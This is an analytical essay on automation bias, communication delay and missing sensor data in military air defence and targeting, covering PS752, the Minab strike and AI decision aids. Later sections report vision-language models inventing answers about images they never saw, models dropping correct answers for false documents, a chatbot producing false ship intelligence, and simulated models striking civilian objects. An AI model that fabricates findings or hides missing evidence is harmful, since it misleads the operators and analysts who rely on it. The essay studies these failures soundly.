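Some people reject an aid without having seen it fail. Several participants in a study by Boussemart and colleagues refused to use the computer's plan because they didn't know the algorithm and believed they could do better. Their performance seemed to suffer most when the orders changed. The participant with the best result under time pressure accepted the computer's plan as good enough, then improved it by reassigning two missiles.

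Because people make both mistakes, adding a person to an AI system doesn't guarantee a better decision. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

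This could be an argument for leaving the AI alone while it is working well, but a damaged link can change whether the AI or the operator is more accurate. Suppose an aid identifies 95% of tracks correctly and an operator working alone identifies 80%. An operator who ignores the aid makes 20 errors per 100 tracks instead of 5. If the aid loses a sensor and falls to 70%, ignoring it becomes the right choice, provided the operator's own sources still work. An average over experiments in which the equipment worked as intended can't show how well people tell these two situations apart.

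### From students to crews

This evidence comes from students with half an hour's practice, so it may not apply to trained crews. Experience does help some professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the ratings themselves and made 12 of the last 40 wrong.

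When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of the images correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, this fell to about 20% among the least experienced and 46% among the most experienced. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got most of those images wrong.

Training and experience can help operators recognise errors, but can also make them less likely to look for any. Mosier's research found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors, perhaps because they had seen the automation work so often. A veteran Air Force officer who took part in the missile-planning experiment said his training had taught him to trust the computer. Patriot crews in 2003 had learned a similar lesson.

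The aids in these experiments also made errors much more often than a working weapon should. Skitka's aid was wrong in 12% of events, and almost a third of the suggestions in Dratsch's main test were wrong. A crew whose aid has been right for months may check less than these participants did. The higher stakes could make the crew check more carefully, but they could also make it reluctant to hold fire when the target might be a real missile.

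Pilots, radiologists and students all follow wrong advice, so air-defence crews probably do too. In a field test of upgraded Patriot software, crews fired on simulated friendly aircraft, which also suggests that they do. But the rates depend too much on the task to be applied to Patriot crews. Even with one simulator in one laboratory, the share of people who accepted a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21% to 75%. Skitka's 65% is therefore a reason to test Patriot crews, but not an estimate of how often they would follow wrong advice.

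Nearly all these participants also judged one recommendation at a time, from an aid that worked in a fixed way. Richard and colleagues expect supervision to be harder when AI agents delegate work to one another, because activity speeds up and the operator has less time to catch a failure before it affects the shared picture. Researchers still need to test that prediction in an experiment with human operators.

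## What happens to judgment when data or answers arrive late, or not at all?

In most of those experiments, participants could see the evidence against a wrong recommendation on the screen or open it with a click. A crew that has to ask headquarters must wait for that evidence while the threat continues to approach.

### A time budget

An air-defence crew can spend on a decision only the time that other steps leave over:

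time to decide = time until the threat arrives − time to form and classify the track − interceptor launch and flight − exchange with whoever the crew must ask

In a hypothetical case, a threat is 30 km from the battery and approaching at 300 metres a second, so it will arrive in 100 seconds. The radar and computer take 25 seconds to form and classify the track, and an interceptor needs 30 seconds to launch and reach the target. That leaves the crew 45 seconds to decide. If the crew asks headquarters about the track and gets an answer in 5 seconds, it has 40 seconds left to use it. If the data link is down and the exchange takes 35 seconds over a busy voice circuit, the crew has 10 seconds left.

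The slower exchange adds 30 seconds, less than a third of the threat's flight time, but it cuts the time the crew has after getting the answer by three-quarters. The crew can't recover those seconds, because the threat, the radar and the interceptor determine the rest of the timeline. As the table shows, a somewhat faster threat over the same distance can leave the crew no time at all.

| Speed of threat | Time until arrival | Left after track and interceptor | Left after a 5-second exchange | Left after a 35-second exchange |
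|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 100 s | 45 s | 40 s | 10 s |
| 400 m/s | 75 s | 20 s | 15 s | None (the answer is 15 s late) |

Even these figures are generous, because they are based on the interceptor meeting the threat as it arrives. If the crew has to destroy the slower threat at least 3 km away, it loses another 10 seconds, and the 35-second exchange leaves no time.

The crew can study the track while it waits for headquarters to answer. With the slow circuit, it still has 45 seconds to look at the object's speed and height, but the answer arrives with only 10 seconds left. The crew can use all 45 seconds to catch an error that the track itself would reveal, but if a friendly jet looks just like a missile on the screen, it has only the 10 seconds after the answer arrives to catch the mistake. If the crew needs 15 seconds to take in an answer and act on it, asking is pointless, although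 the log would still record that the crew consulted headquarters before it fired.

A faster decision aid could recover some of this time. If software classified the track in 5 seconds instead of 25, the crew would have 65 seconds before the exchange instead of 45. But commanders can also use the saved time to take on more targets. Oliverio reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing that AI had shortened decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She doubted that a person supervising several such systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm.

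### How old is the picture?

A position report that is 20 seconds old on an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second can be 5 km out. Software can reduce the error by assuming that the aircraft kept its course and speed. If the aircraft instead made a sharp right-angle turn just after the report, the estimate would be about 7 km out, which is worse than leaving the aircraft's symbol on the display at its last reported position.

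Errors of this size can prevent software from matching a radar track to the friendly aircraft that produced it. Suppose the software accepts a match only when the reported position lies within 2 km of the track. Without correction for movement, a report on this aircraft stops matching after 8 seconds, and the crew sees an unidentified track. Engineers could widen the limit to 5 km so that 20-second-old reports still match, but the software might then mistake a missile passing within 5 km of a friendly jet for the jet itself.

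A crew can allow for the age of a report only if they know it, and a display can easily mislead them about it. A message that waited 20 seconds in a network looks new when it arrives. The crew needs to know when a sensor observed the aircraft, not when the screen last changed.

Some information stays accurate for much longer than a jet's position. The list of aircraft still due back to a carrier may stay accurate for several minutes, and the observers on Gettysburg were relying on an outdated version of it. A building's recorded position stays correct for decades, but the building's use can change without the record showing it.

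### Steady and unsteady delay

Most experiments on delay study remote operation, in which a person steers a machine or moves a pointer. Even very short delays harm performance. MacKenzie and Ware (1993), in *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems*, found that with a lag of 225 milliseconds between hand and cursor, people took 64% longer to reach targets and made roughly three times as many errors.

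People change how they work when delays get longer. In *Remote Manipulation with Transmission Delay* (1965), William Ferrell had people move objects with a remote-controlled hand that responded up to about three seconds late. They stopped steering continuously and instead made a small move, waited to see the result, and then made the next one. This kept them accurate but made them slow, and a crew facing an incoming missile doesn't have time to work that way.

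Engineers usually deal with delay through supervisory control, in which a person sets a goal and the machine handles the details on the spot. Luck, McDermott and colleagues (2006), in *An Investigation of Real World Control of Robotic Assets Under Communication Latency*, tested four levels of automation, from full remote control to full autonomy. With more automation, people finished faster and made fewer errors, and delay hurt their performance less. This is good evidence for letting a robot avoid obstacles by itself, but it applies poorly to asking headquarters for permission to fire. The robot's operator steered, which a machine can do instead, while headquarters supplies knowledge that the machine at the far end doesn't have.

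Unpredictable delay appears to cause its own problems. In their review *Human Performance Issues and User Interface Design for Teleoperated Robots* (2007), Chen, Haas and Barnes noted that operators facing it often overcorrect, for example by oversteering or repeating a command. This evidence is also about steering. For a crew waiting for an answer, whether unpredictable delay is worse than steady delay depends on the deadline.

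If the crew with 45 seconds left needs 15 seconds to use an answer, the answer has to come within 30. If every exchange takes 20 seconds, every answer is in time. If half take 5 seconds and half take 35, the average is still 20, but half the answers come too late. Variation can also help when the average is too long. If every exchange took 35 seconds, every answer would be late, but if half took 5 seconds and half took 65, the average would still be 35 and half the answers would be in time.

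A steady delay also lets the crew tell when something has gone wrong. If answers always take 20 seconds and none has come by then, the circuit or the people at the other end have failed, and the crew has 25 seconds to try another route. If answers sometimes take 35 seconds, the crew can't distinguish a slow reply from a dead circuit until only 10 seconds remain.

### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020, a unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 (PS752) minutes after it took off from Tehran's main airport at 6:12 a.m., killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq used by American troops. Its air defences were on high alert for retaliation, but civil flights were still leaving the airport. The unit had a Tor-M1, a short-range missile system on a tracked vehicle. Before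 the shootdown, its operator waited for an answer to a message that had never arrived. The known errors involved a wrongly aligned radar and the failed message, not a learned AI system.

Iran's civil aviation authority published an initial report that July, which Binnie (2020) summarised for the defence publisher Janes. The crew had moved the vehicle and failed to realign it with north, leaving it misaligned by 107 degrees. Later accounts put the error at 105 degrees.

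This kind of mistake is hard to see from inside the vehicle. A radar that has lost north still measures an aircraft's distance, height and speed correctly, and an approaching aircraft still appears to approach, but the direction is wrong. With an error of 105 degrees, an airliner 10 km away would appear about 16 km from its real position, but its track would still be internally consistent. Aircraft leaving the airport, which lies to the southeast, would seem to come from the southwest, the direction of Iraq.

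The operator therefore needed information from somebody with a correctly aligned picture, which the procedure provided for. According to the Iranian report, the unit tried to tell the Air Defence Coordination Centre about the target within 30 seconds of detecting it. Recordings indicate that the centre never received the message, and the report did not explain why. The centre had cleared PS752 for take-off four minutes earlier, so it might have recognised the airliner and noticed the alignment error. The operator heard nothing back, judged the target to be a threat and fired the first of two missiles, against a standing order to hold fire without the centre's authorisation.

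An answer might not have cleared up the confusion at once. The centre would have had to realise that the unit's target and the airliner were the same aircraft, even though they appeared to be in different parts of the sky. An officer who looked only where the unit was pointing would have found nothing and, on a night when cruise missiles were expected, might have thought the unit could see something the centre could not. But the centre would at least have had a chance to refuse.

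General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the IRGC's aerospace force, said soon afterwards that the operator had ten seconds to decide. If so, even a working circuit would have had to be very quick. But the deadline came from the mistaken identification, because an airliner climbing away from an airport gives nobody a reason to fire within ten seconds. Anyone who works out the time available from a wrong identification will believe there is no time to check it.

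### Operator or command system?

Iran's final report, published in 2021, focused on the operator. Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents on the flight, appointed a forensic team to examine the evidence available outside Iran. The team's *Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* accepted much of the Iranian account. The team thought the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target, and knew of nothing that contradicted Iran's claim that the operator fired without approval. Commanders had probably delegated more authority than usual because of the alert, but the team thought it very unlikely that this included authority to launch without permission.

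In a chapter headed *Command and Control Failures*, the team disagreed that the explanation should stop at the operator's error, arguing that the operator's immediate superiors should have caught an error that large. Nine flights had left the airport before PS752 that day, eight of them after Iran's missile launches. Four of them took off after 4:54 a.m., when Iran said the vehicle moved. If the operator had followed the same procedure for those four, each would have prompted a report of a target coming from the wrong direction, and headquarters knew where the flights really were.

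This argument depends on whether the unit was monitoring air traffic. Iran said that the vehicle went on standby after the move and returned to operation only at 6:07, five minutes before PS752 left. Experts told the team that if standby meant switching off the radar, the crew would have had less chance to notice the misalignment. In that case, there may have been no earlier reports for headquarters to question. The team thought a unit on high alert would probably have stayed in operation, and noted that Iran had offered no evidence for the standby claim. The team's suspicion is reasonable, but it does not establish that headquarters missed four warnings.

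Other criticisms hold either way. Iran had a coordination centre meant to pass civil flight information to the air defences, and it had radar data and flight details for PS752. Iran never showed whether any of this information reached the unit. Nor did it explain why planners had provided no second line of communication when airliners were flying through airspace where they expected an attack. A rule that requires an operator to ask before firing protects airliners only as long as the operator can ask. Whether the operator may fire without an answer is a separate matter, and here the standing order forbade it.

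Hajizadeh attributed the communications failure to jamming or an overloaded system. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming, but that alone would be weak evidence because the team had no access to Iran's military records. Iran's civil aviation authority reportedly found no sign of jamming either, and Tehran's military prosecutor said nobody had substantiated the idea. The Canadian team added that a general disruption should have affected other missile units, and Iran had reported no such problem.

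The team thought overload was more likely, with the alert producing more messages than the circuits could carry or the people at headquarters could work through in time. Such a system can perform well on quiet days and fail during an alert. If one officer needs 20 seconds for each query and ten units call at once, the last unit waits 200 seconds for its answer, even if its radio resists jamming. That is twice the threat's entire flight time in the earlier example.

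Iran and Canada were partly answering different questions. If Iran's account is true, the operator broke the order. A person in that position could have held fire, but the operator was also the only safeguard left once the message had failed, and believed a cruise missile was seconds away. The Canadian team claimed that a properly functioning command system would have prevented the shootdown, which is close to true by definition. The team was more useful in identifying what was missing, above all a backup circuit and proof that flight data ever reached the vehicle.

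### Old records in a working network: Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Iranian state media gave a total of 168. The targeting network had delivered data that was about ten years old, and no account shows that an enemy had cut a communications link.

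The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so accounts of the cause come mainly from anonymous officials. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, and the agency's database still listed it as part of the base, although a wall had separated the two for a decade. A Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

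A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The State Department said the mission's report was not credible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

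By the definition of latency used for radar tracks, the delay at Minab lasted from the building's conversion until the planners choosing targets learned of it, which was after the strike. A faster network would have made no difference, because the record it delivered would still have been out of date.

An intelligence analyst had recorded changes at the site years earlier, but the note never reached the people who needed it because the systems did not exchange data, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder. Public information also showed a school there. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that satellite images revealed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers who did not compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the record, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

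Commanders may also have known that the data was old. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites sources who claim that senior commanders, rushing to provide targets at the start of the war, bypassed database warnings about severely outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the warnings appeared in the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets. If this is right, the commanders differed from the watch on Gettysburg, who believed that their equipment worked. It would help to know how many targets carried a warning, because planners can recheck a handful of flagged sites but soon stop noticing flags that appear on nearly every site.

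### What did the AI system do?

Nobody seriously disputes that AI helped to run the campaign, but sources disagree about its role in the choice of this one target. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was built into Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. However, heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing targets, and Semafor's sources blamed people instead of AI. Crust News, citing Bloomberg, reports that the unpublished investigation found flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI.

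These accounts are more compatible than they seem. Overreliance is a human failing, and an AI system can contribute to a bad strike without making any error. Software that ranks targets correctly from a database will rank a school highly if the database lists it as a naval base. It is still unknown whether Maven proposed the school, only carried a target that officers had already entered, or displayed the record in a way that made it look current.

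Maven's main effect may have been to speed up strikes. CSIS reports that it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before. That averages about one target every 86 seconds. The average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people worked in parallel and could have prepared the list in advance.

Unlike the people in the air-defence cases, the planners of the Minab strike could have checked their information in advance. No missile was flying towards them, and a building would still have been there the next day. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare old and new images of one site, checking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts. That is a lot of work, but the attackers could have done it before the first strikes. They had chosen the date, so the shortage of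 time was largely their own decision.

### What changed afterwards

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian use. The military has added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before commanders authorise a strike.

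The public information is probably the most valuable addition, because it showed the school, which the database did not. Maven still cannot correct the master intelligence databases by itself, so an error that one team finds may remain in the record for the next team. The new flags also help only if somebody acts on them. If Cohen's sources are right, commanders had warnings before the strike and went ahead.

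Lessons from the strike have also spread slowly. Cohen reports that interviews with the service members involved could have helped commanders who were still attacking Iran, but Central Command let only a handful of officers see them. As of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One official said the independent investigation replaced this review and took time to finish because the failures went back years. The investigators had submitted a version in April. In October, Crust News reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the findings until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

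## What do jamming and sensor loss do to an AI recommendation?

The planners at Minab had an outdated record, but an aid with a jammed link or a dead sensor may have no data at all for some of its inputs. How its software handles that gap can change the recommendation more than any working sensor does.

### How an aid adds up evidence

Combining several sources into one estimate is called sensor fusion. The standard method uses odds, the chance that a track is hostile divided by the chance that it is friendly, and takes their logarithm so that evidence can be added:

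log-odds of hostile = prior log-odds + the sum, over all sensors, of log [P(reading | hostile) / P(reading | friendly)]

The prior is the estimate before any sensor reports. Each term in the sum is a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the reading is more common among hostile tracks, negative if more common among friendly ones, and zero if equally common among both.

In an invented example, a ship detects a track on a night when one track in five is hostile, so the prior log-odds are ln(0.2 / 0.8), or −1.39. The ship's own radar shows the track approaching, which is four times as common among hostile tracks and adds 1.39. The ship receives two more readings over a data link. Another ship's radar puts the track at 3,000 metres, which is ten times as common among friendly tracks and subtracts 2.30. A friendly aircraft also reports a position that matches the track. This happens for 90%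 of friendly tracks and, by coincidence, for 4.5% of hostile ones, so it is twenty times as common among friendly tracks and subtracts 3.00. The total is −5.30, or a 0.5% chance that the track is hostile.

If the link fails, the two readings it carried should each add zero to the log-odds. The total is then 0, which means a 50% chance that the track is hostile. This large jump from 0.5% is correct because the best evidence that the track was friendly is gone. The table compares this result with other ways the software might handle the missing readings. It assumes that a height near zero is 30 times as common among hostile tracks as among friendly ones, since some missiles skim the waves.

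| What the software does when the link fails | Log-odds | Chance that the track is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Adds nothing for the missing readings | 0 | 50% |
| Fills in a height of zero | +3.40 | 97% |
| Counts the missing position report as evidence that no friend is there | +2.26 | 91% |
| Does both | +5.66 | 99.7% |
| Keeps using the last height and position match | −5.30 | 0.5% |

While the link works, a missing position report is evidence that a track is hostile, because 95.5% of hostile tracks lack a matching report but only 10% of friendly ones do. Once the link is dead, no track has a matching report, so a missing one no longer helps distinguish hostile tracks from friendly ones. The crew of the Gettysburg had the same problem with missing IFF replies, but here the mistake is inside the software's estimate, where nobody on watch would see it.

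Keeping the last values is often reasonable for a few seconds, since an aircraft doesn't change sides and its height changes slowly. It causes errors if the software has confused the aircraft with a missile flying nearby, because evidence that the aircraft is friendly is then applied to the missile. It also causes errors if the software adds the stored match again at every update, as though a new report had arrived. Three repetitions would cut the estimated chance that the track is hostile from 1 in 200 to less than 1 in a million.

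The 99.7% in the fourth row comes from counting one failure twice. The formula simply adds the sensors together, which is valid only if their readings are independent once the track's identity is fixed. Otherwise, the term for a second reading b has to allow for the first reading a:

log [P(b | hostile, a) / P(b | friendly, a)]

If the same dead link caused both gaps a and b, then b was certain given a, whatever the track was, so this term is zero. The term is also zero when the link works but two sources pass on the same radar's report. The Patriot batteries whose reports of a missile matched in 2003 had probably suffered from the same interference. A program that simply added their reports would have become as overconfident as the soldiers did.

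Adding zero for a missing source is correct only if the failure is unrelated to who is out there. Enemies tend to jam when they attack, so the sudden loss of a link may justify raising the prior that each track on the screen is hostile. But the software should count that evidence only once, even if several sources go quiet, because it comes from a single event.

### Confidence after the evidence has gone

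A learned aid usually doesn't carry out this sum explicitly. Engineers show it many labelled examples and adjust its internal weights until its outputs fit the labels. The aid needs a value for every input, so a missing source needs a stand-in. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) lists three: a stream of zeros, a marker that masks the input, and a "null" value learned in training. If zeros weren't used this way in training, the aid may treat a missing height as a very low one.

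An aid's stated confidence may not reveal that jamming or sensor loss has made it less accurate. If an aid is well calibrated, about 95 of every 100 labels it gives at 95% confidence are correct. Calibration depends on the data as well as the model. Many classifiers turn their internal scores into percentages that add up to 100% across the possible labels, and some label will rank highest whatever the inputs are. If the remaining inputs resemble a familiar type of missile, the model can still report 95% confidence when it is right only 70% of the time.

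An aid's average accuracy can be close to its stated confidence even if the aid is badly overconfident when data is missing. Suppose an aid always states 95% confidence. In a test, 95% of the tracks have complete data, and the aid is right on 95% of those. The other 5% lack one source, and it is right on only 60% of them. Its overall accuracy is 93.25%, less than two percentage points below its stated confidence. When an enemy jams that source, every track lacks it, and accuracy falls to 60%, which is 35 points below the stated confidence.

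Researchers have often not measured whether an AI's confidence stays calibrated when inputs are missing. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) reviews methods for coping with missing inputs and finds that the studies behind them tested accuracy but not calibration. Some work outside that review does test calibration. *SimMLM* (2025) uses a training method that discourages a model from doing better with fewer inputs than with more, and reports lower calibration error than the methods it was compared with.

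A related method penalises a model for being more confident with fewer inputs. The penalty is sensible on average but can be wrong for a single track. If radar alone indicates a 90% chance that a track is hostile and a friendly position report then arrives, the extra data should lower the aid's confidence.

Another approach reports a margin based on past errors instead of a single percentage. If 95% of an aid's position estimates were within two kilometres of the truth on test data, it reports each new position with a margin of two kilometres. This is a simple form of conformal prediction. *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities* (2026) trained a model on all its sources and replaced one source's data with zeros. Margins set on complete data were too narrow in the harder cases. A single margin set on data with a mixture of gaps was sometimes wider than necessary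 in easy cases and still too narrow in hard ones.

The remaining option in that experiment was to set a separate margin for each kind of gap. The software then needs accurate information about system health to identify which source is missing. It also needs test data with the same kind of failure, and according to the paper, a new kind requires new data. This is a serious limitation in war, because an enemy can cause failures that nobody recorded beforehand. The experiment also removed the same source from every example, whereas a jammed link may come and go several times during one engagement.

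Calibration also determines whether an aid can usefully abstain, meaning decline to give a label when it is unsure. If engineers set it to abstain below 90% confidence, but its confidence stays at 95% after a sensor fails, it will keep giving labels when the crew most needs it to abstain.

### Describing an image that never arrived

The clearest recent evidence on missing inputs comes from tests of vision-language models, which take both images and text. The tests used ordinary and medical images rather than military ones, but a drone feed that drops out leaves a similar gap in the model's input.

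*MIRAGE* (2026) gave leading models the questions from six well-known tests of visual understanding, three of them medical, without the images. The models described images they had never received and reasoned from those descriptions. On every test, their score without the images was more than half their score with them.

A good score on an image test is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that an answer alone can't show whether the model used the image, so it compares each answer with the one the model gives when the image is missing. A military tester could do the same by switching off the drone feed and rerunning the test. If the score hardly changed, the model was probably getting the answers from the questions themselves.

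Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, blanked out the images in 9,000 trials with nine open-weight models. The models refused to answer in 47.8% of the trials. In another 28.1%, the model internally detected that the image was blank, and the blank affected its output, but it still invented an answer. In 18.6%, the answer didn't depend on the image, and in the remaining 5.6%, the model didn't detect the blank.

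Human raters found that 80% of the invented answers contained no sign that the image was missing. If that share holds across all the trials, more than one in five trials ended with an answer that a reader could not have recognised as invented from the text.

The Qwen3-VL models refused in 93% to 98% of trials, while Pixtral-12B gave an answer in 72%. Inventing an answer is therefore avoidable in this kind of model, and an army could use a simple test to reject the worst ones. But a completely blank image is about the easiest gap to detect. A frozen frame from two minutes ago looks like a normal image, so these refusal rates do not show how the same models would handle one.

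An aid may also lose its images but still receive text, such as patrol reports. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) notes that work on the calibration of vision-language models has typically assumed that the models receive both images and text. It treats confidence with text alone as a separate problem, which suggests that buyers shouldn't rely on a calibration test that used complete data to cover this case.

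### False data is harder to notice than missing data

Jamming removes terms from the fusion sum, while spoofing adds one that may have the wrong sign. Suppose the ship in the example has only its own radar and the position report. A matching report then lowers the chance that the track is hostile from 50% to about 5%. That figure is correct as long as only 4.5% of hostile tracks match a friendly position. If an enemy can make half of them match, a match is only 1.8 times as common among friendly tracks as among hostile ones, instead of 20 times, and the true chance that a matching track is hostile is about 36%. The aid will still show 5% because it is still using the 4.5% match rate.

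Jamming is usually detectable at the receiver, but if software fills the gap with a default or old value, everyone who uses the data downstream sees a normal reading. For them, the jamming has much the same effect as spoofing, although the enemy sent no false data.

*The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) gives some idea of how learned models handle a false source. It tested models on questions about an image, and also gave them a document that was sometimes false. When the document contradicted the image, the models changed many answers they had previously got right.

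| Model | Correct answers abandoned when the document was false |
|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 34.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 47.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 62.3% |
| LLaVA-0.5B | 71.4% |

These are small or older open models, though the paper concludes that the problem is not limited to open ones. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would do better. Skitka's students followed 65% of an aid's wrong instructions even though the right reading was on the same screen, which is a reason not to assume that people would.

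When a document and an image conflict, trusting the document is usually the better choice if documents are right 99% of the time and the model reads images correctly 90% of the time. *The Illusion of Grounding* therefore compares the models with an ideal observer that weights each source by its reliability. The right weights change when an enemy starts to tamper with a source, but a model that learned its weights in peacetime has no basis for changing them unless it receives a signal to do so.

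### Language models that work without a network

The most capable language models usually run in distant data centres, so a unit that loses its network connection can't use them. One solution is to run a smaller model on a local computer. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built a local aid of this kind for image analysts in the Brazilian Air Force, who identify radars and command posts in reconnaissance photographs by comparing them with a technical manual.

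The aid runs on a laptop. It splits the manual into short passages and turns the manual's diagrams into written captions. When an analyst asks a question, the aid finds 20 passages similar in meaning to the question, ranks them with a second model, discards any that score too low and gives at most five to the language model. The language model has instructions to base its answer on these passages and cite them, so the analyst can look up where the answer came from. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation.

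In a pilot study, four analysts took a ten-question multiple-choice test on electromagnetic waves and antennas with the manual available. The aid matched their score of 8 out of 10 and took 7.1 minutes, while the analysts averaged 26.5. Ten questions are too few to show that the aid and the analysts are equally accurate. Dantas and colleagues have not yet tested analysts working with the aid, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would notice its wrong answers.

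An offline aid keeps working when the network fails, but its information stops updating. It can still describe an enemy radar from its stored manual, but it can't tell the analyst whether a friendly unit moved into the area an hour ago. If asked, the aid should say that it has no current information. Whether it does so needs to be tested separately from how well it answers questions the manual covers. Citations help only if the analyst notices that a claim lacks one or that the cited passage doesn't support it.

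The captions create a less obvious gap. A small vision model writes them in advance, and the language model then finds them among the ordinary text. If a caption omits a feature of an antenna, the language model can't tell from the caption that the diagram showed it.

Other military tests of language models have mostly examined which actions the models select. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, all since superseded. Every model attacked civilian objects in some simulations, and averages ranged from 0.90 such strikes per simulation for Gemini-2.5 to 3.47 for LLaMA-3.1. Drinkall compared models and regions. A test for degraded communications would instead have to give one model the same crisis twice, once with a full set of reports and once with some removed, and check whether its output included a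 request for the missing ones.

### The Chinese ship

During the war with Iran in spring 2026, an intelligence report falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. This is the best-known recent case of a language model supplying false military intelligence. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

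*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises what four sources told CNN. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on both public information and classified intercepts, and its answer was wrong about what the ship was carrying. With a second round of help from AI, the analyst wrote this up as a formal intelligence report, which other parts of the military then received. Armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the report more closely and stopped the operation.

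The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. A chatbot's answer invites some suspicion, but an intelligence report in the usual format suggests that an analyst has weighed several sources. The format apparently made the claim about the cargo more believable without adding any evidence. A reader who had also seen the original intercepts might have taken the report as confirmation of them, again counting one source twice.

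Fluent writing makes such gaps hard to see. A lost source may leave an empty field on a radar screen, but in a paragraph, a model's guess looks the same as a sentence based on an intercept. Human analysts guess too, but intelligence services train them to use phrases such as "we assess" and "we have no information on". A model can produce those phrases even when they are not based on any measure of its confidence.

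CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, adds that CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon and the regional special operations command did not respond to CNN. The published accounts leave out what the analyst asked, how carefully the analyst checked the answer, and what made the officials look again.

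They also don't say whether the manifest data was incomplete. If it was, the chatbot probably filled a gap with a plausible guess, as the models in *MIRAGE* did with missing images. If the data was complete and the chatbot misread it, that was an ordinary error. Nobody has suggested that jamming or a failed link was involved. The case is good evidence that a false AI-written report can travel far before anyone traces it to its sources, but weak evidence about how lost data affects a language model.

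It is also a case in which human checking worked, though only just. Unlike a Patriot crew, the officials had time to go back to the underlying intelligence while a slow ship stayed at sea. The case does not show how often such checks succeed. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before and the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to get unrestricted access to investigate this case and the Minab strike.

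### Which lessons from older systems still apply?

Most of what went wrong with Patriot and Aegis could happen with a learned aid. Engineers wrote Patriot's rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile to treat the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of an enemy. A learned aid can pick up the same assumption from its training data if enemy aircraft in that data never reply. Failures with a shared cause will produce errors in it as easily as they did in the Patriot batteries in 2003, and its operators will have just as little to check it against if the link is down.

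Engineers can find and repair such a fault in Patriot by reading its rule, seeing that it depends on IFF, and changing it. With a learned aid, they have to discover the dependence by experiment, for example by removing the IFF input and seeing how the labels change, and then retrain the model. Retraining may alter the model's behaviour elsewhere, so they also have to repeat their earlier tests.

A programmer can also write a rule that gives no label unless height, speed and IFF data are all less than ten seconds old. A learned aid will usually produce some output from whatever data it receives, unless engineers add a similar check in front of it. Such a check is simple software, and a learned aid needs it at least as much as Patriot did.

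It is also harder to warn crews about a learned aid's errors. In 2003, the Army could have told Patriot crews that a friendly jet coming in to land might look like an anti-radiation missile. If a learned aid's errors depend on subtle combinations of inputs, its makers may not be able to describe the danger simply enough for a crew to remember.

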